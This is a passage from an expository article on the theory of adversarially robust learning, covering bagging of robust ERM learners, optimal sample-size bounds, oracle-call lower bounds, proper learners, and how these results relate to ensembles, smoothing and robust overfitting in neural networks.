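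The first step shows that many subsets make many errors. The vote trained without example i consists of the hypotheses h_A for all subsets A that omit i, which are half of all subsets. Since the vote is wrong at z_i, at least half of these hypotheses are wrong there. So at least a quarter of all 2^n subsets give a hypothesis that mislabels z_i. This holds for each of the q hard examples, so the average number of errors per subset is at least q/4. Let g be the share of subsets that make at least q/5 errors. These make at most q errors each, and the others make fewer than q/5, which gives

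q/4 ≤ g q + (1 - g) q/5.

Solving for g shows that at least 1/16 of all subsets make q/5 or more errors.

The second step shows that no single pattern of errors can come from many subsets. Record for each hypothesis at which of the q points z_i it is wrong. Because the correct labels are fixed, the number of possible patterns is the number of ways H can label q points. By Sauer's lemma this is at most (eq/d)^d when q is at least d. Some pattern with at least q/5 errors must then come from at least

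2^n / (16 (eq/d)^d)

subsets. But if h_A is wrong at z_i, then A cannot contain example i, because robust ERM is right on every perturbation of the examples it trains on. All subsets that produce this pattern therefore omit the same q/5 or more examples, and only 2^(n - q/5) subsets do that. Comparing the two numbers gives

2^(q/5) ≤ 16 (eq/d)^d.

At q = 60d, the left side is 4,096^d and the right side is about 16 · 163^d, so the inequality is false. The gap widens as q grows, so q must be less than 60d.

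To see the contradiction when d = 1, suppose there were 60 hard examples. At least one subset in 16 would lead to 12 or more errors. There are at most 61 error patterns, so some pattern with that many errors would come from at least one subset in 976. But only one subset in 4,096 omits a given set of 12 examples.

The proof applies Sauer's lemma to H at q fixed points, not to the robust loss class, so it works even when U(x) or v is infinite. It can fix those points because a vote fails only when half its members are wrong at the same perturbation. A single robust ERM has no such bound. Suppose the n training examples are different centres from one large block of the 2019 class. When any one example is removed, robust ERM may return a hypothesis with a private point in that example's ball. It then makes n leave-one-out errors, each at a private point of a different hypothesis.

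Hanneke and Shaeiri also sketch an information-theoretic version of the proof. Every error of h_A reveals an example that is not in A, so the pattern of errors contains an amount of information about A proportional to q. But there are at most (eq/d)^d patterns, so the pattern can contain at most d log₂(eq/d) bits. Therefore q is at most of order d.

The 2022 conjecture also follows from a bound on leave-one-out error. When an edge joins two datasets that have n - 1 examples in common, the vote trained on those examples gives the shared perturbation z a label, and the edge can be directed towards the dataset for which that label is correct. An example then has an outgoing edge only if the vote trained without it fails on it, so every dataset has at most 60d such examples. Montasser was the first to point out that the conjecture follows, using his own leave-one-out bound, whose constant is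 not explicit.

### From leave-one-out errors to robust risk

The examples are independent draws from P, so the one left out can serve as a new test example. The expected robust risk of the vote is therefore at most 60d divided by the number of examples, counting the test example. For d = 10 and 60,000 examples, the bound is 600/60,000, or 1%. The constant 60 has to cover the case d = 1 and is larger than needed for larger d. When d is 10, the last inequality of the proof already fails at q = 350, so the expected risk is below 0.6%. At this sample size, the 2019 bound would be useless for a class whose d* is as large as possible.

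An expected risk of 1% still allows a risk above 10% in as many as one run out of ten. PAC learning requires a small risk with probability 1 - δ, and the number of extra examples needed for this should grow only with log(1/δ). Both 2026 papers achieve this with a technique that Aden-Ali and co-workers published in 2023. Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner trains a separate vote on the first t examples for every t from n/4 to n - 1, then outputs the majority of these votes.

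Example t + 1 is a fair test of the vote trained on the first t examples, because that vote has not seen it. The total number of errors in these tests equals the sum of the votes' true robust risks, up to a constant factor and random fluctuations of order log(1/δ). We can bound this total by working backward through the examples. If we know which t + 1 examples came first but not their order, each is equally likely to have come last and served as the test. The probability of an error is then the fraction of leave-one-out errors among them, which is at most 60d/(t + 1). Summing over all t gives at most 60d ln 4, or about 83d, expected errors. For d = 10 and 60,000 examples, that is at most 832 expected errors in 45,000 tests.

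The average robust risk of the prefix votes is therefore of order (d + log(1/δ))/n with probability at least 1 - δ. The majority vote over them fails on an example only if at least half of them mislabel the same perturbation of it, so its robust risk is at most twice the average.

### A learned threshold for the agnostic setting

In the agnostic setting, a robust ERM may fail on examples it has trained on, so the second counting step no longer works. Majority voting is also a problem. The vote fails on an example once half the voters mislabel the same perturbation of it, so its error can be twice the voters' average error. This matters little when the voters' errors are close to zero. But if the best hypothesis in H has a robust risk of 20%, an agnostic learner has to get close to 20%, and a bound of 40% is too weak.

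Hanneke and Shaeiri therefore keep the score of each input, which is the share of voters that label it +1. The loss of the score on an example is the largest share of voters who mislabel any one of its perturbations. Let r be the number of robust errors that the best hypothesis in H makes on the sample. To bound the leave-one-out losses, fix the worst perturbation of each example as before, and draw a random subset A. Inside A, the hypothesis h_A makes no more robust errors than the best hypothesis for the whole sample, which makes r/2 there on average. Outside A, h_A may make more. But a coin toss decides whether each example falls inside or outside A, so classical theory limits the expected difference between the two error counts to order √(dn), even for the hypothesis in H where it is largest. The losses therefore total at most r + C√(dn) for some constant C.

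The second term grows with the sample, which would spoil the rate when r is small. So the proof subtracts a small number α from each loss and replaces negative results by zero. If s examples have a loss above α, the total is now at most

r + C√(ds) - αs,

and this never exceeds r + C²d/(4α), whatever s is.

To turn scores into labels, the learner averages the scores from every prefix whose length is between one third and two thirds of the sample. It uses the last third of the sample to choose a threshold u, and its final classifier outputs +1 wherever the averaged score is at least u. For choosing u, each example can be described by a single number, which is the highest averaged score in U(x) if the example is negative and the lowest if it is positive. The classifier fails on a negative example if u is at or below that number, and on a positive example if u is above it. Choosing u is therefore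 the ordinary problem of learning a threshold on a line, which has VC dimension 1 however complicated H and U are.

A good threshold exists because a random one is good on average. If 30% of the voters give +1 to the worst perturbation of some negative example, a threshold drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 fails on this example with probability 30%, which is exactly the loss of the score. Averaged over thresholds, the robust risk equals the average loss, without the factor of two, and at least one threshold does no worse than the average. (To use the subtraction of α, the proof draws the threshold u between α and 1 - α, which introduces a factor of 1/(1 - 2α).) The learner does not need to know α, d or the lowest achievable risk.

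### The final rates

Let R* be the lowest robust risk in H. Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner has, with probability at least 1 - δ, a robust risk of at most

R* + C ( √(R* (d + log(1/δ)) / n) + (d + log(1/δ)) / n ),

where the constant C does not depend on the class, the perturbation map or the distribution. In the realizable setting, where R* is zero, a sufficient sample size is therefore of order

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε,

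and in the agnostic setting it is of order

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε².

No learner can improve on these bounds by more than a constant factor across all perturbation maps, because the map U(x) = {x} gives ordinary learning, where lower bounds of the same order have long been known. In that case, the counting argument also gives a new, short proof of the optimal bound that Hanneke first obtained in 2016.

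Several bounds on the number of examples needed for easier versions of the problem are now out of date. Montasser points out that the factor log k for k perturbations disappears, as does the dependence on the number of pixels and on γ in learning with tolerance. The older methods still have the advantage of running robust ERM only once and outputting a member of H or something close to it.

The new rates are consistent with the theorem of Schmidt and colleagues about Gaussian data, because the rates compare the hardest distributions for standard and robust learning, and Gaussian data are easy for both. An adversary can greatly increase the number of examples needed for an easy distribution, but it can increase the worst-case number by at most a constant factor.

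For a particular perturbation map, the number of examples needed can also be far below d, and bagging may then be a poor choice. Bagging uses U only at the training examples, and Montasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that a learner restricted in this way can fail. In their example, the inputs come in pairs, one positive and one negative, with a third point between them. U makes this point a perturbation of one member of the pair, and H contains hypotheses that label the points in between in every possible way. A learner given U everywhere can determine the correct label of each point without any data. A learner given U only around its training examples has to guess for every pair it has not seen. The class has infinite VC dimension, so the example doesn't contradict the 2026 theorems.

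### Proper learners and the projection number

The majority vote is usually outside H, but for some classes a member of H can approximate it. The projection number K of a class measures how well. It is the smallest whole number K ≥ 2 such that, for every finite list of hypotheses in H, possibly with repeats, some member of H agrees with the list's majority vote wherever fewer than 1/K of the list disagrees with that vote.

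For thresholds, K is 2, because the majority vote of any list of thresholds is the same as their median. For intervals on the line, K is 3, if the empty set counts as an interval. It cannot be 2, because the majority vote of [0, 2], [4, 6] and [0, 6] is positive at 1 and 5 but negative at 3, with only one of the three intervals disagreeing at each point. Three is enough because if more than two thirds of a list of intervals contain a point a, and more than two thirds contain a point c, then more than one third contain both points and everything between them. So no point between a and c can get -1 from more than two thirds of the list. The shortest interval that covers every point contained in more than two thirds of the list therefore has the required property.

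The six-ball class has K = 15. When all 15 hypotheses vote, 14 of them label each private point +1, yet every hypothesis in the class labels some private points -1. In a block of size m, K is at least the number of hypotheses, C(3m, m), so the joined class has an infinite projection number.

Bousquet and co-workers proved in 2020 that a finite K gives a proper learner for ordinary realizable learning, with a sample of order K² (d log K + log(1/δ))/ε. Binomial bagging improves this to

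(K d log K + log(1/δ)) / ε,

and Hanneke and Shaeiri showed that the new bound also holds against an adversary, for every perturbation map. Their proper learner forms the same 2^n robust ERMs and outputs the member of H that the definition of K provides. If this hypothesis, trained without example i, mislabels some z_i in U(x_i), then at least a share 1/K of the voters must mislabel z_i too. The two counting steps work as before with 1/K in place of 1/2. For high probability, the learner cannot take a majority over prefixes, because that could leave H. It draws a few of the prefix hypotheses at random, on the order of log(1/δ) of them, and keeps the one with the fewest robust errors on fresh examples.

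With intervals, this proper learner can succeed where plain robust ERM fails. Suppose all labels are -1 and, for every group of inputs, some point lies in the perturbation sets of those inputs and no others. An interval containing only that point then fails on every input in the group and on no other input. As with the private points of 2019, robust ERM may pick the interval that fails on exactly the inputs it has not seen. The proper learner still succeeds with a sample of order (1 + log(1/δ))/ε, because K is 3 and d is 2.

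### How the two papers compare

| | Montasser | Hanneke and Shaeiri |
|---|---|---|
| Training data for each voter | Draws with replacement from a random prefix | Each example of a prefix kept with probability 1/2 |
| Source of the leave-one-out bound | Exchange of order and a bound on squares | Counting subsets with Sauer's lemma |
| Realizable sample size | (d + log(1/δ))/ε | (d + log(1/δ))/ε |
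| Agnostic excess risk | √((d log² n + log(1/δ))/n) | √((d + log(1/δ))/n), and less when R* is small |
| Further result | How many runs of robust ERM are necessary | Proper learners for classes with finite K |

Montasser's preprint was the first public paper to give the linear bound for the realizable setting. Hanneke and Shaeiri acknowledge this, and write that they had independently established all their results before the preprint appeared. Montasser's agnostic bound comes from the 2019 reduction to the realizable setting, which adds the factor log² n. Only Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner reaches the optimal agnostic rate.

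Both papers disclose substantial help from AI systems. Montasser used ChatGPT Pro and Codex while developing several of the ideas and proofs. Hanneke and Shaeiri write that their main technical ideas came from a long exchange between themselves, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro and Fable 5, and they take full responsibility for the content.

Both appeared as preprints, and neither lists a journal or conference that has reviewed it. The realizable result is still well supported, because two different arguments prove it and one of them is short enough to check by hand. Montasser's version uses the recent bound on squares only to remove a logarithmic factor. The optimal agnostic rate has only one proof, which is longer, and its threshold step uses a lemma from another 2026 preprint, by Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy.

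## How many robust ERMs the vote needs

The proofs in the last section analyse votes that are far too large to compute. With only 20 examples, Hanneke and Shaeiri's vote has 2^20 voters, about a million, and Montasser's has 20^20, about 10^26. A practical learner has to pick some of these voters at random, and each one requires an oracle call, which is one run of robust ERM treated as a black box.

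### Drawing the voters at random

A random sample of the voters can get a close vote wrong. If 51% of all the voters label some perturbation correctly, a random hundred of them may well produce the wrong majority, and the adversary can use that perturbation. Montasser therefore proves a stronger leave-one-out bound, in which an example counts as an error if at least a quarter of the voters mislabel the same perturbation of it. The number of such examples is still of order d, with a larger constant.

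So on all but a small fraction of new examples, fewer than a quarter of the voters are wrong at each perturbation. If the share of wrong voters in the random selection is within 1/8 of the share among all voters at every input, then fewer than 3/8 of the selected voters are wrong at each perturbation of these examples, and their majority is right. By the same lemma as in the 2019 paper, this accuracy takes on the order of d* + log(1/δ) random voters.

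For each voter, Montasser's algorithm picks a random number t between n/4 and n - 1, draws t examples with replacement from the first t, and runs robust ERM on them. A larger sample makes each call to robust ERM take longer, but the number of calls doesn't depend on n or ε.

Hanneke and Shaeiri sample the voters separately for each prefix of the data. This takes on the order of d* + log(n/δ) robust ERM calls for each of about 3n/4 prefixes, or 45,000 prefixes when n = 60,000. Montasser avoids the factor of 3n/4 by choosing a new prefix for every voter. The same method should work for binomial bagging, since his lemma about averaging over prefixes holds for any scores.

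| Learner | Setting | Oracle calls, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|---|
| Montasser and colleagues, 2019 | Realizable | n^d |
| Hanneke and Shaeiri, sampled version | Realizable | n (d* + log(n/δ)) |
| Montasser, 2026 | Realizable | d* + log(1/δ) |
| Montasser, 2026 | Agnostic | d* (log n + log(1/δ)) |

For d = 10 and 1,000 examples, the number of calls falls from more than 10^23 to order d*, where d* is at most 2,047. The work outside the calls falls from order n^(d d*) to order d* n.

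### Parallel and sequential training

Once the sample is fixed, the voters in bagging do not depend on each other, so a thousand machines can train a thousand voters in the time it takes to train one. The 2019 learner's boosting rounds have to run in sequence because each depends on the ones before. *Optimal Parallelization of Boosting* (2024) describes this as boosting's one severe drawback, since the number of rounds multiplies the training time.

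Karbasi and Larsen proved in *The Impossibility of Parallelizing Boosting* (2023) that no boosting algorithm can avoid this without exponentially increasing the total training work. According to *The Cost of Parallelizing Boosting* (2024), even slight parallelization requires exponentially many calls in each round. These results do not apply to bagging because its base learner, robust ERM, is stronger. Boosting assumes only a learner that does somewhat better than guessing, whereas robust ERM makes no robust errors on its subsample in the realizable setting.

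Montasser's agnostic learner is only partly parallel because the 2019 reduction it relies on boosts the bagged votes. The calls within a round can run at the same time, but the rounds must run one after another.

### Two calls are not enough when d = 1

The number of oracle calls can be exponential in d because d* can be, although the number of examples is only linear in d. Montasser proved that an exponential number of calls is unavoidable in general. For every d and every sample size n, he constructs a perturbation map and a collection of classes with VC dimension d and d* = 2^(d+1) - 1. For any learner that makes at most d* - 1 oracle calls, there is a class in the collection and a realizable distribution for which the learner's robust risk exceeds 1/5 with probability at least 1/3.

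The learner is given the collection of classes and the perturbation map, but not the particular class it must learn. It can run robust ERM on any dataset, evaluate the returned hypotheses at any input, and output any classifier.

When d is 1, d* is 3, so the theorem concerns learners that make two calls. Each class has K hypotheses, h_1 to h_K, where K is unrelated to the projection number. Every input has a hidden type, which consists of a label and at most one index. All hypotheses give the input that label, except the one with that index, if the type includes one.

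| Type of input | h_1 | h_2 | h_3 | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+1; none) | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| (+1; 1) | -1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| (+1; 2) | +1 | -1 | +1 | +1 |
| (+1; 3) | +1 | +1 | -1 | +1 |
| (-1; none) | -1 | -1 | -1 | -1 |
| (-1; 1) | +1 | -1 | -1 | -1 |
| (-1; 2) | -1 | +1 | -1 | -1 |
| (-1; 3) | -1 | -1 | +1 | -1 |

All eight patterns of labels on h_1, h_2 and h_3 occur, so d* is at least 3. It is exactly 3 because no input splits four hypotheses two against two. The class also cannot shatter two inputs, because that would take four hypotheses, one for each pattern of labels, and each input would split them two against two.

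The inputs come in many blocks. Each block contains one input of every type, ordered by a separate random permutation. The learner sees an input's block and its position in that block, but not its type.

One hypothesis, h_t, is the target. To generate an example, P picks a random block, a random label y, and a random set A that contains each index other than t with probability 2999/3000. The adversary may then use any input in the block whose type has the label y and either no index or an index in A. A hypothesis h_i fails on the example exactly when i is in A, so h_t never fails and the problem is realizable. (The unperturbed x is an extra point. Every set of inputs in a block is the perturbation set of some such point, so the map U reveals nothing about the types.)

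Suppose the two calls return h_1 and h_2, and neither is the target. In a block that the learner has not seen, exactly two inputs get -1 from h_1 and +1 from h_2. One has type (+1; 1), where h_1 is wrong, and the other has type (-1; 2), where h_2 is wrong. The target labels the first +1 and the second -1, but the learner can't tell which is which, because the random permutation makes either equally likely to be the positive one.

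Any classifier must still label these two inputs. If it labels both +1, the adversary can fool it on almost every negative example in the block, and if it labels both -1, on almost every positive one. If it gives them different labels, it has an even chance of getting them the wrong way round, and then the adversary can fool it on almost every example. The expected risk is about 1/2 in each case. Even an improper learner cannot distinguish the two inputs by combining the labels of h_1 and h_2, because each of these predictors gives both inputs the same label.

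Three different hypotheses are enough. At most one of them is wrong at any input the adversary may use, so their majority vote is always right.

### Ruling out lucky calls and leaks

The learner could still succeed if the oracle returned the target. To make this unlikely, Montasser chooses K based on the sample size n, with K = 3000^(n+1) for d = 1. Each example leaves about one in 3,000 of the wrong hypotheses, so about 3,000 remain after n examples, and nothing in the data distinguishes the target from them. Two oracle calls therefore return the target with probability below 1/1000. There are also enough blocks that the probability of the next example falling in one the learner has already seen is below 1/1000.

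A subtler problem is that robust ERM has to break ties, and its choice could depend on the hidden permutations. The learner could then infer something about unseen blocks from the names of the returned hypotheses. But for n = 10, there are about 1.8 × 10^38 hypotheses, so two names carry at most about 254 bits, while the construction has 88 million blocks. Montasser shows that this information changes the odds in an average unseen block by less than 1/1000.

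The expected robust risk, averaged over permutations and targets, is therefore above 0.49, so the learner's expected robust risk must also be above 0.49 for at least one fixed class and target. If p is the probability that the risk exceeds 1/5, then p + (1 - p)/5 is above 0.49. This gives p > 0.36, which is more than the theorem claims.

For larger d, a type can contain up to 2^d - 1 indices. When d is 2, the limit is three indices and d* is 7. If six calls return h_1 to h_6, inputs of types (+1; 1, 2, 3) and (-1; 4, 5, 6) both get -1 from the first three hypotheses and +1 from the other three. In general, the learner has at most d* - 1 = 2(2^d - 1) hypotheses, which can always be split into two groups small enough to appear in a type.

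The class depends on the sample size, as in the 2019 impossibility proof. On the class for d = 1 and n = 10, two calls fail with 10 examples, but with 12 examples a single call returns the target with probability above 99.9%. The theorem therefore rules out learners that use fewer than d* calls and a sample size that depends only on d, ε and δ. For a particular class, more examples can sometimes make up for fewer calls.

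### Three ERMs without an adversary

In ordinary learning, the number of calls need not depend on d*. The number of ERMs in Larsen's bagging grows only logarithmically with n. Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Majority-of-Three*, studied a majority vote of three ERMs, each trained on a separate third of the sample. They proved that the vote's expected error is of order d/n, whereas a single ERM's can be worse by a factor of log(n/d). They also conjectured that the vote achieves the optimal bound with high probability, which Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026) proved in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*.

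The majority is wrong at x only if at least two of the three ERMs are wrong there. If p(x) is the probability that an ERM trained on a random third of the data is wrong at x, two independent ERMs are both wrong there with probability p(x)². The average of p(x)² is at most of order d/n, by the bound on squares that Montasser uses for bagging. There are three pairs of ERMs, so the expected error of the majority is at most three times this average.

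The three ERMs have to be trained on separate parts of the sample. Hans Simon had earlier proposed training them on the first part, the first two parts and the whole sample, which gives two of them more data. Aden-Ali and colleagues showed that for some classes this is worse than optimal by a factor of log log(n/d). Rawal and Zhivotovskiy's result settles the rate, but the constant in their bound is 10^7, so the bound is vacuous until n exceeds ten million times d.

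This argument fails against an adversary, who can see all three voters and then look for a perturbation where two of them are wrong. In Montasser's class for d = 2, any three hypotheses other than the target are all wrong at the same input. For h_1, h_2 and h_3, that input is (+1; 1, 2, 3) when the label is +1 and (-1; 1, 2, 3) when the label is -1. The adversary can use this input on nearly every example, so the vote of these three has a robust risk above 99.9%.

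### Other access and easier classes

The lower bound applies only to learners that can access the class only through robust ERM. A learner given the permutations could use them to find each input's type and output the label contained in that type. The resulting classifier has zero robust risk, and constructing it requires no examples or calls to robust ERM.

In 2020, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro studied a learner that can call only an ordinary learning algorithm (*Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*). It boosts that algorithm on all perturbations of the training inputs until the vote makes no robust errors, then uses the vote in place of robust ERM. With k perturbations per input, this takes on the order of (log n + log k)² + log(1/δ) calls, and the number of examples doesn't depend on k. They also proved that, in the worst case, such a learner needs at least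 log(k)/log(2/ε) calls.

If the learner can't list the perturbations and only has an attack that finds a perturbation that fools a given classifier, it may need to call the attack k times, even with ERM. An online learner, which updates after each mistake, avoids the dependence on k. If the online learner makes at most M mistakes on any sequence that some hypothesis fits, on the order of (M/ε) log(M/δ) examples and attack calls are enough.

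A class with a large d* does not always need many calls. When U(x) contains only x, robust ERM is ordinary ERM, and three calls are enough for any d*. For halfspaces, d* is at most about d, so the number of calls bagging needs grows at most linearly with d. A single robust ERM is enough for halfspaces against the usual bounded attacks.

### When the learner is efficient

Montasser concludes that an efficient algorithm for robust ERM gives an efficient robust learner in the realizable setting, though this also requires d* to be of moderate size. If efficient means polynomial in d, then d* = 2^(d+1) - 1 is too large, however fast each call to the algorithm is. For halfspaces and feed-forward networks with 0-or-1 units, d* is small enough.

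Montasser and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Bubeck and co-workers, who found a problem that is easy to learn without an adversary but, under plausible assumptions about computational complexity, intractable to learn robustly. Bagging needs an efficient robust ERM, and if d* is moderate, Montasser's theorem implies that none exists for this problem under the same assumptions.

In the agnostic setting, Montasser also requires an efficient way to check whether a hypothesis in H makes a robust error on a given example. The learner needs this check to decide which examples to keep. During boosting, the learner must also check bagged votes, which may be harder. For a single halfspace, measuring the distance to the boundary is enough, but for a vote the learner has to search U(x) for a point where half of the voters are wrong at once.

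## What leaving the class means for trained networks

When engineers train a neural network, the class H is the set of functions that the chosen architecture can compute, one for each setting of its weights. Adversarial training picks one setting, so it is a proper learner for that class. The 2019 theorem shows that proper learners can fail, and the bagging theorems show that a vote of exact robust ERMs succeeds given enough data. These results may suggest training several networks and letting them vote, but whether such a vote leaves the class depends on which class is meant.

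### A vote of networks is a larger network

If N networks have the same architecture and W weights each, a single network of that architecture usually cannot compute their majority vote. A larger network with NW weights can, by placing the N networks side by side, with no connections between them, and adding a last layer that takes the vote. If N is odd, this layer can output the median of the N scores, because the median is positive exactly when most of the scores are. Ordinary networks can compute a median because most of them consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A median can be built from maxima and minima, and ReLUs can compute both, for example max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b - a).

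So the same vote is improper for the small architecture and proper for the large one. A fully connected network N times as wide can also compute it if a voting layer is added. Two neighbouring hidden layers of 100 units have 10,000 weights between them, so ten such networks have 100,000. A network ten times as wide has a million, and 900,000 of them are set to zero to compute the vote.

The number of examples still depends on how the learner builds the vote. If the voters come from a class of VC dimension d, the class of all votes of N hypotheses can have a VC dimension of order N d log N, and a learner that searches this whole class needs enough examples for that larger dimension. Bagging trains each voter separately, so it needs a number of examples proportional to d.

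### Which practices leave the architecture

A very small network shows the difference between averaging predictions and averaging weights. Let the inputs be numbers, and let each network have one hidden unit, so that its score is

f(x) = c + a · ReLU(wx + b).

A network with one hidden ReLU unit labels x with +1 if its score is at least 0. As x increases, the score either never rises or never falls, so the label changes at most once along the line. Averaging the scores of the two networks 1 - 2·ReLU(x) and 1 - 2·ReLU(-x) gives 1 - |x|, which is positive between -1 and 1 and negative on both sides. A network needs two hidden units to produce these labels. Averaging the weights instead gives w = 0, a network in the original class that scores 1 everywhere and behaves like neither of the two.

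| Practice | Does the result stay in the original architecture? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Voting or averaging predictions | Generally no | The result needs all N networks |
| Averaging weights | Yes | The result is one setting of the same weights |
| Distilling a vote into one network | Yes | The final classifier is a single network |
| Randomized smoothing | Generally no | The result is a vote over noisy copies of the input |
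| Ensemble adversarial training | Yes | The other networks only supply training examples |
| Early stopping | Yes | The result is an earlier setting of the same weights |

Distillation trains one network to imitate the labels of a larger model. For the 2019 class, it would lose the benefit of voting, because the impossibility theorem covers every learner that outputs a member of H, including one that takes a vote first. Distillation can work when the class has a finite projection number, because some member then agrees with the vote wherever the majority is large enough. The proper learner of Hanneke and Shaeiri is an idealized form of distillation.

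Randomized smoothing adds random noise to an input many times and outputs the label that the network gives most often. In a fully connected network, adding a fixed noise vector to the input has the same effect as changing the biases of the first layer. Smoothing over N noise vectors is therefore a vote of N networks that differ only in those biases. A vote of halfspaces that differ only in bias is again a halfspace, because they are parallel, but a vote of networks with hidden layers is usually a function outside the original class. Smoothing such a network is therefore usually improper, even though it stores only one set of weights. The bagging theorems don't cover smoothing, because they require voters trained on different subsamples.

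The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes ensemble adversarial training as retraining one network on adversarial examples made by attacking other networks. The name is misleading because only the retrained network makes predictions afterwards.

### Whether a wider network is enough

Adversarially training a wide network may not replace voting, even if the network can compute the vote. The larger class still contains all the bad hypotheses of the smaller one, and robust ERM may still return them.

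Adding the constant classifier "always +1" to the 2019 class shows this. In the six-ball example, after the learner has seen the centres of balls 1 and 2, the constant classifier and the six hypotheses from before all make no robust errors on the sample. Robust ERM may return any of these seven. If it returns h_34, its expected robust risk is 1/4, as before. If it picks one of the seven at random, the expected risk is 6/7 of 1/4, or about 21%. On a block of size 10, after ten different centres, the constant classifier is one of 184,757 hypotheses that fit the sample, so a random choice almost never picks it.

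Enlarging the class has made proper learning possible, but robust ERM can still fail. The learner also needs a way to select the constant classifier over the others that fit the training data equally well.

One candidate is smoothness. If a network's score changes slowly with the input, it cannot be clearly positive at a training input and negative at a private point very close to it. A learner that chose the smoothest function that fits would choose the constant classifier here. Gradient descent may favour smooth functions to some extent even when the training objective does not reward smoothness. The counterexample does not show whether it does, because it allows the learner to choose badly among classifiers that fit equally well.

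### Bagging as overparameterization

Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest viewing bagging as a form of overparameterization, which means using more weights than are needed to fit the training data. Bagging adds capacity by combining several models instead of enlarging one. They base the comparison on research on smooth networks and on ensembles, and they say that it does not imply a formal equivalence.

The first of these concerns the law of robustness, which Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021. The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the fastest rate at which its output changes as its input moves. For a broad family of distributions on inputs with p coordinates, a network that fits n noisy labels with a bounded L needs at least on the order of np parameters. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so np is about 154 million.

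The law is about fitting the training data smoothly. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connected it to performance under attack on new data. They consider predictions of real numbers with squared error. Let σ² be the noise in the labels, so that no predictor has a true average error below σ². Suppose a function has average error e < σ² on the training data, which means that it has memorized some of the noise. An adversary who moves an input by at most ρ changes the prediction by at most Lρ, so the robust error on the training data is at most (√e + Lρ)². The true robust error is at least σ². The gap between the two is therefore at least

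σ² - (√e + Lρ)².

For example, if σ² = 0.25, e = 0.01 and Lρ = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.21. A smooth function that memorizes noise must look more robust on its training data than it is on new data.

More and colleagues then derive an upper bound on such a gap for all functions with Lipschitz constant L. They combine the two bounds to show that L must grow at least in proportion to n^(1/p), the same rate that Wu and co-workers had found without an adversary. For images this growth is negligible, since n^(1/p) is about 1.004 when n = 50,000 and p = 3,072. A refined bound for functions with small robust error depends on ρ, and it levels off as n grows if ρ is fixed above zero. Neither bound includes the number of parameters. More and colleagues note that it enters only under further assumptions about the distribution, such as those of Bubeck and Sellke.

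None of this involves votes, but a simple calculation suggests how averaging could help. If N functions each have Lipschitz constant L, and no two of them change in the same place, their average has a Lipschitz constant of at most L/N. Private points fit this case because each hypothesis makes its errors in a different place. If all the functions are steep in the same places, averaging does not make the result less steep.

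Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) compared ensembles with wide models in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*. They studied random-feature models, which are networks with one hidden layer of fixed random units, so training adjusts only the last layer. Each model has more units than training examples and uses the smallest weights that fit the data exactly. Under mild assumptions on the random units, the average prediction of infinitely many such models equals the prediction of a single infinitely wide model at every input.

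Two predictors that agree at every input have the same robust risk, so in this setting averaging infinitely many models protects against an adversary no better than infinite width does. For finite models the agreement is weaker. Dern and colleagues compared M models of D units each with one model of MD units. Averaging M predictions divides their variance by M, and using M times as many units has about the same effect, so the two have similar error. In their experiments on housing prices, ensembles of small neural networks also did about as well as single networks with the same total number of parameters. These results concern differences averaged over inputs, but an adversary can search for inputs where the difference is large.

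More basically, the equivalence does not carry over to bagging because the proofs for bagging depend on each voter being trained without some of the examples. In the ensembles of Dern and colleagues, every member fits the same training set and only the random units differ. If every voter in the six-ball class were trained on the same two centres and broke ties the same way, all would return h_34, and so would the vote.

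Hanneke and Shaeiri cite a 2025 analysis of least-squares regression that uses a method closer to binomial bagging. Each model is trained on a random subset of the data that includes each example with a fixed probability. Averaging the models suppressed the sharp rise in error that single models show when they have only just enough parameters to fit their data. That analysis has no adversary either.

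### Robust overfitting

The best-known evidence that adversarial training generalizes badly comes from Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. They trained more than 75 networks and measured robust error throughout training. Their attack, projected gradient descent, starts from a random perturbation and repeatedly moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the loss, pulling the result back whenever it leaves the allowed range.

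On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255, robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Robust training loss then kept falling, but robust test error rose to 51.4% by the end of training. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting. It also occurred on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 (images in 100 categories) and the much larger ImageNet.

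| Dataset | Largest change per pixel | Lowest robust test error | Error at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The ImageNet figure for the end of training is uncertain by almost nine percentage points. The lowest errors are slightly too low, because Rice and colleagues used the test images to find them. Even so, the error rose on every dataset, and also when they limited the total size of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel.

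In ordinary deep learning, by contrast, engineers usually train until the network fits its data almost perfectly, and the test error keeps falling or levels off. This difference resembles the one between ERM and robust ERM in the theory, but the resemblance alone does not show that the 2019 theorem explains these experiments.

These experiments show that fitting the attacked training images as closely as possible can be worse than another way of choosing from the same class. They do not show that networks need improper learners. The network with 43.2% error has the same architecture as the one with 51.4%, so early stopping, which found the better one, is a proper learning method. Rice and colleagues found that early stopping alone matched nearly all the recent improvements to adversarial training. For example, the TRADES method had a reported error of 43.4%, but its error was 50.6% when they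 let it run to the end.

In the experiments, changing the network's width did not remove robust overfitting, although wider networks could still generalize better, as they do in ordinary training. Penalties on the weights and standard ways of altering the training images did no better than early stopping. Adding unlabelled images was the one partial exception. It produced better networks at some points in training, but the results were erratic.

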